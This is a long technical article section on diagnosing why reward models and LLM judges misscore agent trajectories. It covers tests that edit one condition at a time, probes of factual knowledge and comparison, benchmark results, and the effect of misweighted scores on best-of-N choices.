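| Test | Condition overlooked | Fact absent | Fact present but unused | Depends on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the last animal | Scores nearly equal | Nearly equal or wrong order | Nearly equal or wrong order | Either order |
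| Name the dragonfly in the instruction | Nearly equal | Dragonfly ahead | Dragonfly ahead | Dragonfly ahead |
| Ask the base model for both lifespans | No bearing | Wrong | Right | Varies with what counts as life |
| Ask it to compare the animals in both orders | No bearing | Answer follows the order | Right, or follows the order | Varies with what counts as life |
| Let it reason first | No bearing | Little change | Right more often | May mention both ways of counting |
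| State the lifespans in the input | Nearly equal | Dragonfly ahead | Dragonfly ahead | Follows the stated way of counting |

### Change one condition at a time

Two real attempts usually differ in many ways, so the first step is to make a pair that differs in only one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a feature that might explain why one answer outscored another by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

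Plausible explanations usually fail this test. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for the scores of three reward models, only 35–38% passed in both directions. Imperfect edits may have caused some of the failures. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that a language model rewriting an answer can only approximate a change to a single attribute.

Trajectories are often easier to edit cleanly than prose. In ScienceWorld, the final choice is two lines: the command to focus on the dragonfly and the simulation's reply confirming it. A tester can replace the dragonfly with the chipmunk in both lines and change nothing else. For the toothpaste, the edit would change "with Fluoride" to "Fluoride Free" wherever it appears on the product page. For the shade, the tester could choose a different size of the same product, after checking that the price stays the same.

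A small change in score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a shade that meets every condition scores 3.0, the same shade in the wrong colour scores 1.5, and in the wrong size 2.8. The drop of 0.2 could mean that the scorer gives size little weight, or that size has no effect and the score changed for some other reason. Edits that should make no difference, such as rewording the agent's search, help distinguish the two. If these edits typically change the score by 0.3, the drop of 0.2 is no evidence that size affects it. If they typically change it by 0.02, size does affect the score, but the scorer gives it too little weight.

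*DynaCF* (2026) measures the effect of such harmless edits on pairs. With y_c as the better attempt, y_c′ as its edited version and y_r as the worse attempt, the margins before and after the edit are

$$m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r), \qquad m' = r(x,y_c') - r(x,y_r)$$

The change |m − m′| measures how sensitive the score is to the edit, and a negative m′ means the worse attempt now scores higher. The worse attempt's score cancels out of the change, so it affects only whether the ranking flips.

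In the lifespan task, equal scores for the dragonfly and the chipmunk would have two possible explanations. The scorer may ignore the agent's last choice, or it may take the choice into account but be unable to identify the right animal. To find out which, the tester can rewrite the instruction so that it requires no biology, as in "focus on the parrot egg, then on the baby dragonfly." The tester then scores both attempts with the new instruction, because scores are comparable only within one instruction. If the dragonfly now scores higher, the scorer does take the last choice into account, and the original problem is in judging the lifespans.

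The tester needs more than one pair of animals. Repeating the same pair doesn't help, because a reward model normally gives the same input the same score. If the tester uses ten different pairs whose order nobody disputes, a scorer that guessed would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

### Ask the base model for the fact

A reward model cannot output words, as *reward-lens* (2026) explains, so the tester has to ask its base model about dragonflies.

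ARMAP's scorer was built from VILA, a model that can answer questions. Chen and colleagues trained the scorer with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small additions to them. Removing the additions and the score layer therefore recovers the original VILA. VILA's answers are only indirect evidence about the scorer, since training may have changed how the network uses a fact. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models to their base models, even after controlling for the preference data, but these are differences in values, not factual knowledge.

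A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate storing a fact from recalling it. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it in a setting close to its training, for example by completing a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model also correctly answers four ordinary questions about it, which vary the wording and ask about the relation in both directions. For each question, they sample eight answers and require a majority of the gradable ones to be correct.

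One study tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts. The smallest, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts and could not infer them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98%, but without reasoning they still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. A missing fact could therefore plausibly explain a small scorer's error but is unlikely to explain a large judge's. However, the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess, and the rough lifespan of a common animal is probably easier to guess.

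A tester could ask VILA, in several wordings, how long dragonflies and chipmunks live, and also have it complete a passage about dragonflies. Rough answers are enough. If VILA repeatedly gives weeks or months for the adult dragonfly and years for the chipmunk, it has the fact. If it gives the dragonfly ten years in nearly every sample, the fact is probably missing.

The conclusion that a scorer lacks a piece of knowledge is always less certain than the conclusion that it has it. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model's most likely answer can be wrong while the right one is among its unlikely answers, so it is worth sampling more than once. Repeated sampling can still miss knowledge the model has. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model's internal state identified the correct answer perfectly, but the model practically never produced it in large numbers of samples.

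Adding a multiple-choice question is useful because a scorer only has to recognise the right animal, not name it. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on questions asked from the less familiar end of a relation when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose it from a list of options.

### Compare the two items in both orders

A model that can state two lifespans may still give the wrong answer when asked which is longer. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* that this happens often. They tested ten open language models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ten numerical attributes, including the lengths of rivers, the heights of buildings and the heat of chilli peppers. For each attribute they took up to 1,000 items and paired each with one item from the upper half of the range and one from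 the lower half.

The researchers asked about each pair using six prompts, three for the larger item and three for the smaller. They ran each prompt with the items in both orders, making twelve questions per pair. They also asked for each item's numerical value separately, in three wordings, and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. This let them check whether a model's direct comparisons agreed with its own values.

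Models ranked items correctly more often when they gave a number for each item than when they compared items directly. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B ranked items better than much larger models when giving numbers, but worse when comparing directly. The method slightly favours the numbers, because when a reply contained several, the researchers kept the one closest to the true value. They also dropped questions without a usable answer, including 11.4% of the questions for Llama 3 8B.

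Three superficial cues swayed the comparisons: which item came first, how popular each item was, and how closely its name was associated with words such as "tallest" or "longest". For instance, the name of the Red Fort in Delhi, which is 33 metres high, is more closely associated with words for tallness than the name of Colonius, a 266-metre tower in Cologne. These cues often point to the right answer, since people write more about big cities and high mountains. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a subset in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's numbers.

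On this subset, they divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. Order had the largest effect of the three cues, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the largest models' own numbers was around 1.5. A simple statistical model using only the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did.

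Larger models were more selective about when they used their numbers. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when these were accurate and far apart, and relied on the cues when the numbers were unreliable. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not do this, so they often followed a misleading cue even when their numbers were good. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that this selectivity explains why the larger models compare items better, even where their numbers are no better.

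Swapping the order of the two items is an easy way to detect the strongest cue. Lehmann and colleagues tried this on answers that both the cues and the model's numbers could explain. In almost all the models, about 30% of these answers stayed the same after the swap even though the cues now predicted the other item, which suggests that the models had based them on the numbers. Many answers from small and mid-sized models changed with the order.

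For the dragonfly, the tester would ask whether a dragonfly or a chipmunk lives longer, swap the order of the animals, and then repeat both questions with "less long" instead of "longer". The "less long" questions matter because most models were less accurate when asked for the smaller item, and ARMAP's recorded error concerns the shortest lifespan. If VILA gives the right lifespans but picks whichever animal comes first, it has the fact but does not use it reliably.

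These results give reason to doubt small scorers like ARMAP's. To judge whether the dragonfly has the shortest life of the three animals, the reward model has to compare their lifespans and output a single score without writing the lifespans down first. At 3 billion parameters, it is also smaller than the models that failed to use their knowledge selectively.

But Lehmann and colleagues tested language models answering questions, not reward models, and animal lifespans were not among their attributes. They note that training a model to rank items might change the result. A reward model also scores each attempt separately, so the order of the two attempts cannot affect its scores, but the order of the animals in the room description might.

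### Let the model reason first

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5–9 percentage points, and agreement between the models' answers and their own numbers rose by about as much. That agreement was still far from complete, partly because the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

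Written reasoning is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. For example, when asked whether Mount Davis or Grand Colombier was lower, Qwen3 32B correctly chose Mount Davis, giving heights of 1,482 and 1,547 metres in its reasoning. But when asked separately for the heights, it had given 2,160 and 1,686 metres, which would make Grand Colombier lower. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres.

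An improvement after reasoning is evidence that the model had stored the fact. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. If VILA compares the animals wrongly at first and correctly after reasoning, it had probably stored the fact. But those percentages come from models trained to reason, and a small model like VILA may gain less. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps even with simple one-step facts. They also found that a false intermediate statement makes a wrong final answer more likely, so the tester should check those statements too.

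This test cannot be run on ARMAP's reward model itself. If its base model ranks the animals correctly after reasoning and the reward model still prefers the chipmunk, the most likely explanation is that the score doesn't use a fact the base model has. The output format may account for some of that loss. *RRC* (2026) compares two reward models built from the same 3-billion-parameter base model and trained on the same preference data. The one that wrote its preference as text ranked answers much better than the one that gave a score, though most of the advantage disappeared when the models were used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

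### Put the fact into the input

The last test adds the missing fact to the input for both attempts, for example "Adult dragonflies live for weeks or months, and chipmunks for two or three years." If the dragonfly then scores higher, the scorer can use the fact when given it, and supplying facts is a promising repair. This change doesn't show whether the scorer lacked the fact or failed to use it, so the questions to the base model come first.

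Any added sentence might shift the scores, so the test needs two controls. One is a sentence of similar length about something irrelevant, and the other swaps the lifespans. A scorer that uses the information should rank the dragonfly higher with the true sentence, rank the chipmunk higher with the false one, and keep its original ranking with the irrelevant one.

If the ranking does not flip, the scorer may have overlooked the word "shortest", or it may be unable to use a kind of sentence that never appeared in its training trajectories. It may also hold a contrary belief that outweighs the sentence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this last problem in LLM judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave thirteen judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate against the reference. Then they replaced the reference with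 a false one.

The judges often marked a candidate as wrong although it matched the reference they had been told to use. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges could follow the procedure and failed because the reference conflicted with their beliefs. Asking GPT-4o to reason first increased the drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 66.2.

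Newer judges may be less affected. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. *Task Matters* (2025) also finds that GPT-4o tends to rely on its own knowledge when grading, but suggests that the problem could be worse in stronger models. That prediction is based on a different task, while Lee and colleagues measured grading directly, so their result for GPT-5 is the better guide.

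The effect was weaker where a judge probably had less firm knowledge, such as on questions about fast-changing facts. A small reward model with no clear information about chipmunks might therefore accept the sentence readily, while one that had learned a wrong lifespan might not.

### When the answer depends on the user

None of these tests can find a fact that does not exist. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's knowledge failures as missing assumptions about the subject, the environment or common sense that it needs to complete an under-specified task. A better-informed agent could supply such assumptions itself, but general knowledge cannot reveal a particular buyer's preference between colour and size.

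An ambiguous question can make a scorer look wrong, as in a small example from *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026). A judge graded an answer to the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" against a reference that took the question to be about the cast of the 2003 film. The answer said that the boy and the girl have no names, and the judge accepted it. The researchers counted this as the judge's only mistake in 30 answers, but they also call the judge's reading the more obvious one, and only the person asking could say whether the answer was right.

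For the window shade, a tester can ask several people which of the two imperfect purchases they would rather keep, without telling them which one scored higher. If nearly everyone chooses the shade that fits, the importance of size is common sense, and the earlier tests apply. If 60% choose the shade in the right size and 40% the one in the right colour, a scorer that has no information about the individual buyer will be wrong for at least 40% of them, whichever shade it ranks higher.

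The tester can then add a priority to the instruction, first "the size matters most to me" and then "the colour matters most to me". If the ranking follows the stated priority both times, the scorer can already adjust its weights and lacks only information that the user could give. If the white shade wins both times, asking the user will not help until the developers change the scorer. The same test works for the dragonfly, with one instruction that counts only adult life and another that counts the years as a larva.

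## How much reward models know

Testing a scorer in this way takes time, so a developer choosing between scorers usually looks at benchmark results first. Some benchmarks include factual questions, but a scorer needs more than knowledge to do well on them, so a low score does not prove that it lacks knowledge.

### Picking the accurate answer

Malik and colleagues included 475 factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, all from people's real conversations with chatbots. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the accurate answer the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One question is about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One of its inaccurate answers includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, and another has each team playing at least four innings in a Test match, although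 no team bats more than twice.

The table gives some of the results published with the benchmark in 2025. The last column corrects for guessing, assuming that a scorer either recognises the accurate answer or picks at random.

| Scorer | Accurate answer ranked first | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 87.2% | 83% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | 84.6% | 79% |
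| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 77% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3 billion) | 76.2% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 57% |

A reward model with 3 billion parameters outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that almost certainly knows far more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is even odder, because that model was used to make the answer key. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, assembled the groups of four, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was the most accurate. They kept a question only if Claude's choice matched GPT-4o's label, so Claude had picked the right answer to every question in the final set. Yet when they tested it as a judge, asking it either to pick the best answer or to rate each one separately, it was right on only 73.3% of the questions.

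Chance variation between runs could explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from what the researchers asked for, since a judge asked for the best answer may choose a fuller or better-written one even if it contains a mistake. Either way, the model could identify the accurate answer but often didn't reward it, so its score on this benchmark understates what it knows.

The agreement rule removed about 30% of the candidate questions. Two models are more likely to disagree when neither knows the fact, so the remaining questions disproportionately cover facts that language models know. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how a scorer would handle obscure facts.

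The wrong answers also make the test easier than real use. Some contain ordinary mistakes, while others come from models that Malik and colleagues instructed to make subtle factual errors. Scorers did worst when all the wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes, but there were too few such answers, so more than half of the questions use deliberate errors. An agent's mistakes are ordinary, so a scorer will probably catch fewer of them than its benchmark result suggests.

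Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which allows a comparison of the effects of size and training data. They trained five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. On the factual questions, the best reward models trained on Tulu scored 69.1% to 75.4%, and those trained on Skywork scored 60.2% to 63.2%. For the same base model, training on Tulu gave a score 8.5 to 12.9 points higher. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters with the same data added only 5 to 8 points.

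Preference pairs are a poor way to teach facts, so the choice of collection probably had more effect on how heavily the reward models weighted accuracy than on which facts they learned. But the comparison favours Tulu, because its collection is more than three times as large and its preferences come from GPT-4o, which also did the first sorting of the benchmark's answers. Some of Tulu's advantage may come from agreement with GPT-4o.

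Despite these faults, the factual questions help in choosing a reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and trivia. The reward models' average success correlated more closely with their scores on the factual part of the benchmark than with their scores on any of the other five parts. None of the seven sets involved an agent acting in an environment.

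### What larger scorers learn

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the better one. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve other sets of pairs.

Six of these sets, covering mathematics, programming, instruction-following and difficult exam questions, have objectively correct answers. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the largest model improved on all six. Where the loss rose, millions of extra pairs were not helping, though the model didn't necessarily get more rankings wrong,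 since a confident mistake raises the loss more than a less confident one.

Small reward models can learn to judge some facts. On another of the twelve sets, which contains chat answers with factual errors inserted, all three sizes improved steadily with more data. The GPQA results probably differ because rejecting a wrong answer there requires working through a hard problem, whereas an inserted error in an ordinary chat answer often conflicts with something that even a small model has read.

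Later results from the same study fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, without the forum data. On the test with inserted errors, the larger model chose the better answer 85.7% of the time and the smaller one 82.2%. The gap was much wider on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, where the larger model scored 79.0% and the smaller one 68.0%. Both did badly on GPQA, scoring 62.5% and 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A tenfold increase in size may therefore bring only a modest gain on everyday facts.

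Early in the forum training, the models picked the better answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% when it was the shorter. With more training, the first figure stayed about level and the second slowly rose. A reward model trained on few pairs may therefore rely on whatever surface feature usually goes with the better answer. ARMAP's reward model for WebShop was trained on only a few thousand pairs, but those pairs differ from forum answers in many ways, and length may not have been a useful cue.

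Size had a mixed effect in ARMAP too, where Chen and colleagues' larger reward model helped the strongest agent but slightly lowered the scores of two weaker ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models checking each other's answers, suggests a reason. Larger models were more useful as checkers, but checking helped less when the model being checked was also larger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. A small reward model may already catch the obvious failures of weak agents, leaving a larger one little to add. However, the two drops are small enough to be chance, and ScienceWorld tests much besides knowledge.

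### Judging whole trajectories

Scoring an agent means reading a long record of its actions, which may be harder than judging a single answer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 of these records, called trajectories, from agents built on four language models. They cover 351 web tasks, from shopping to office software. Six experts labelled the trajectories as successes or failures. A second expert also labelled a portion of them and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

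The researchers then tested twelve LLM judges, mainly on precision, the share of trajectories a judge called successful that really were. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes.

The benchmarks' own grading programs made the opposite mistake of rejecting successful attempts. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. On a question about which national park is closest to Maine's largest city, one program rejected a correct answer because the agent had put "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence.

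These errors can mislead developers about how well an agent performs. On WebArena, one of the study's five benchmarks, the experts found that an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3% of its tasks, while the GPT-4o judge marked 52.6% as completed.

When Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes, they found four common types, and a missing fact about the world was not among them:

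- The judge believed an agent that misdescribed the page, such as one that opened the second product in the first row and thought it was in the second row.
- It accepted an agent's claim to have finished a step, such as applying a search filter, when the step had failed.
- It overlooked a detail of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, and the agent put the right cereal in the cart without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.
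- It misunderstood an action. One agent found the travel time that the user wanted but then reported the task as impossible, and the judge still counted this as a success.

The cereal case is closest to ARMAP's toothpaste case, where the reward model also missed a condition that anyone could read in the record. Lù and colleagues did not count how often each type occurred. A lack of knowledge may matter more in tasks that require more knowledge.

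A newer benchmark, from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares trajectories in pairs, as best-of-N sampling does. Its 1,171 pairs come from agents that use software tools to answer requests, and both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. Many of the worse trajectories are real failures. The researchers made others by altering a trajectory, for instance by dropping or swapping one of the user's constraints, introducing a budget mistake or substituting one named item for another.

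Panels of three language models scored the trajectories against written criteria, and the researchers discarded pairs that remained ambiguous. Two people then checked a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on refusing unsafe requests.

No scorer did very well. The table shows average accuracy over the benchmark's seven parts, where guessing would give 50%.

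| Scorer | Kind | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 70.0% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | Reward model | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 68.5% |
| InternLM2 (7 billion) | Reward model | 67.0% |
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27 billion) | Reward model | 52.8% |

GPT-5 has far more knowledge than a 7-billion-parameter reward model, yet it did only 1.5 points better. One reason may be that the agents' tools supply most of the facts, so the scorer mainly has to check whether the agent used the results correctly and followed the request.

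The labels may be another reason. GPT-5 agreed with them only 45.8% of the time on the hardest planning conversations. With just 73 pairs, that result can't be distinguished from guessing, but a much smaller model (Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters) reached 60.2% on the same pairs. GPT-5 may have applied a different standard from the panel's, in which case its score understates its ability.

Accuracy was fairly steady on inputs under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for LLM judges, probably because they read both trajectories at once, while a reward model reads them one at a time.

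Wang, Hu and colleagues also report that when a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the trajectory that carried out the original plan. More general knowledge would not help here, because the change is already in the conversation.

### The missing test of relative importance

None of these benchmarks measures whether a scorer weights one condition correctly against another. *AgentRewardBench* labels every trajectory a success or a failure, so a shade in the wrong size would get the same label as one in the wrong colour. The pairs in *Aligning Agents via Planning* have a similar limitation to ARMAP's, since the better trajectory has to meet all the critical requirements. The benchmark's criteria do rank some faults above others, for example treating an invented tool result as worse than a redundant search. But that ranking concerns how an agent should behave,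 not which of the requested conditions matter most to the user.

Malik and colleagues encountered the question of relative importance and designed *RewardBench 2* to avoid it. One part of the benchmark adds a precise constraint to an ordinary question, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four answers meets it. This is a good but hard test of whether a model overlooks conditions. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the answer that met the constraint 66.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did so only 41.9% of the time.

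The researchers considered it unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than an excellent one that ignores it. They therefore took all four answers to a question from the same model, to keep the quality about equal, and removed constraints that tended to spoil the answers. A benchmark with one correct choice per question needs some such rule, but the rule excludes exactly the comparison needed in the window shade example.

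Another part of *RewardBench 2* comes closer, with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." To do well, a scorer must rank every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. This tests the size of score differences as well as their direction. A similar test for shopping could require a scorer to deduct slightly more points for the wrong size than for the wrong colour, if people agreed that the wrong size was worse.

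Tests of subjective preference involve trade-offs, because a person choosing between two imperfect answers has to decide which faults matter more. *WorldPM* includes three such test sets, with preferences from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4. On all three, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, regardless of model size.

Style explains some of this. Chatbot users and GPT-4 tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers, while the reward models came to rely less on style as they trained. Once the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion model did better on human preferences than the 7-billion one, but more training data still brought no improvement. These sets mix too many qualities to show how a scorer weighs any two of them, but the results give a reason to doubt that training larger reward models on more votes will be enough to eliminate misweighting.

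### Is checking a fact easier than recalling it?

ARMAP rests on the premise that evaluating is easier than generating. Chen and colleagues cite work in complexity theory, where checking a proposed solution often takes much less computation than finding one. They also tested the premise by training VILA, the model underlying their reward model, to act as an agent. It scored 18.6 on ScienceWorld, while the small Phi agent scored 28.3 when the VILA reward model guided its tree search.

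The comparison with the VILA agent is not entirely fair, because the guided system combined two models and could explore up to ten trajectories. When the guided system used best-of-N instead of tree search, it scored 20.0, only slightly more than VILA alone.

The premise is plausible for a purchase, which the reward model can compare directly with the instruction. But to check that the dragonfly has the shortest life, the reward model needs the same knowledge that the agent needed to choose it.

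Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains by checking its own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model rate each answer as correct or incorrect, and kept those with high ratings. The generation-verification gap is then

$$\text{gap} = (\text{accuracy of the kept answers}) - (\text{accuracy of all answers})$$

A positive gap means the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones better than chance. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap was practically zero. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 answered 29.1% correctly and gained at most 0.8 points by filtering. The 72-billion-parameter version answered 41.5% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds almost no information.

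Small sudoku puzzles gave a very different result. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of them on a typical attempt, but filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because even checking a sudoku takes more reasoning than they could manage. So the premise can fail either because the scorer lacks a fact that the agent also lacks, or because the scorer is too weak to do the checking.

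An important limit of the trivia result is that Song and colleagues had each model check its own mistakes, which are answers it already finds plausible. A scorer more often judges answers it didn't write.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied that situation with invented facts, so they knew what each model had seen in training. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 150 such facts, each in ten wordings, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the sentences. After each pass over the data, they asked the models to supply the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a plausible wrong one.

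Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could recall it. With more training, recall usually caught up, though in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models, it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. A model can therefore usefully judge facts that it can no longer recall, but only if it has seen them often enough to recognise them and not so often that it can recall them just as well.

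Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used real facts that people write about to different degrees: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

These figures imply that a scorer can often recognize the right answer when it couldn't have supplied it. Suppose one agent reports the right score of a game, another reports a wrong one, and GPT 5.4 judges each report independently. It accepts only the right report in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2%. In the remaining 27% or so, it accepts both or neither. If it breaks those ties at random, it chooses the right report 84% of the time, although it could have supplied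 the score itself only half the time.

This is consistent with the result on trivia, because Davidson and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues used the errors that each model had produced. An agent and a scorer built on similar models may well share their errors, and then the scorer would gain less than this example suggests. Models from different companies also share some errors. On share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same question more than twice as often as expected by chance. Shared errors could also enter the answer key of benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2*, which depends on two models agreeing.

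### Common, rare and changed facts

These results suggest how a scorer's reliability should vary with the kind of fact. The table applies them to a scorer based on a large, recent model.

| Kind of fact | Example | Can the model supply it? | Can it judge an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Roughly how long a chipmunk lives | Usually | Usually |
| Less common | The score of a basketball game from 2013 | About half the time | Usually |
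| Rare | The winning numbers in an old lottery draw | Rarely | Often little better than guessing |
| Changed | The head of a company that recently replaced its chief executive | Usually the new answer, if training covered it | May accept both the old and the new answer |

The last row comes from another experiment by Davidson and colleagues, who taught a model an invented fact and then trained it on sentences with a new answer in place of the old one. When asked for the answer, the model gave the new one. But when asked to check an answer, it accepted both, since nothing in the training sentences marked the old one as false. News reports have a similar gap, because reporters writing about a new chief executive rarely add that earlier articles are out of date.

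Recent models show a weaker form of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a particular song had held a particular place on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A scorer with this weakness might give an up-to-date answer and an outdated one nearly equal scores, and an irrelevant difference, such as length, could then decide between them.

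The smaller versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a wider gap between recognition and recall, and their ability to reject false statements declined more than their ability to accept true ones. A reward model that accepts statements too readily will often fail to distinguish between two attempts. More reasoning did not improve overall accuracy at recall or recognition.

ARMAP's reward model is far smaller than GPT 5.4, so a missing or unused fact is still a plausible explanation for its choice of the chipmunk. It would be surprising if a current frontier model didn't know the rough lifespan of a common animal.

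The other two recorded errors would be less surprising in a large model. GPT-4o missed that nobody had bought the cereal, and Claude Opus 4 usually failed to pick the one answer that obeyed a precise constraint. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably overlook less. A frontier model surely knows that a window shade has to fit the window, but no result here shows how much weight it would give to fit when the other shade is the right colour.

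## What a wrong score does to an agent's choice

An agent can still choose the right window shade when its scorer gives colour too much weight, because the error matters only when the agent has to settle for a partial match. How often it has to settle depends on the agent, the number of attempts and how it uses the scores.

### Best-of-N with the wrong weights

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose each attempt to buy the white shade has a 0.1 chance of a full match, a 0.3 chance of matching only in colour, a 0.3 chance of matching only in size, and a 0.3 chance of matching in neither. A scorer that puts colour first ranks the four outcomes in that order.

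With best-of-N, the agent buys a white shade in the wrong size if no attempt is a full match and at least one has the right colour. No attempt is a full match with probability 0.9^N. Subtracting the cases in which no attempt has the right colour either gives

$$P(\text{right colour, wrong size}) = 0.9^N - 0.6^N$$

An agent whose scorer puts size first also buys this shade sometimes, but only when no attempt has the right size. It does so with probability 0.6^N − 0.3^N. The difference between the two results is the harm caused by the weights.

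| Attempts (N) | Full match bought (either scorer) | White shade in wrong size, colour first | White shade in wrong size, size first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With one attempt, the agent has nothing to choose between. With a few more, it is likely to have both kinds of partial match but no full match, so the harm grows, reaching 0.44 at six attempts. After that, full matches become common enough to reduce the harm. ARMAP's shopping agents explored at most ten trajectories, and with ten attempts the agent in this example would still buy the wrong shade about a third of the time. The average matching reward would be the same for both scorers for any number of attempts.

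The harm falls only because the scorer always puts a full match first. If it ignored size completely, as ARMAP's reward model may have ignored the word "free" in the toothpaste example, a full match would tie with any other white shade. Only a quarter of the white shades in this example are the right size, so an agent that broke ties at random would buy a white shade in the wrong size about 75% of the time, even after 30 attempts.

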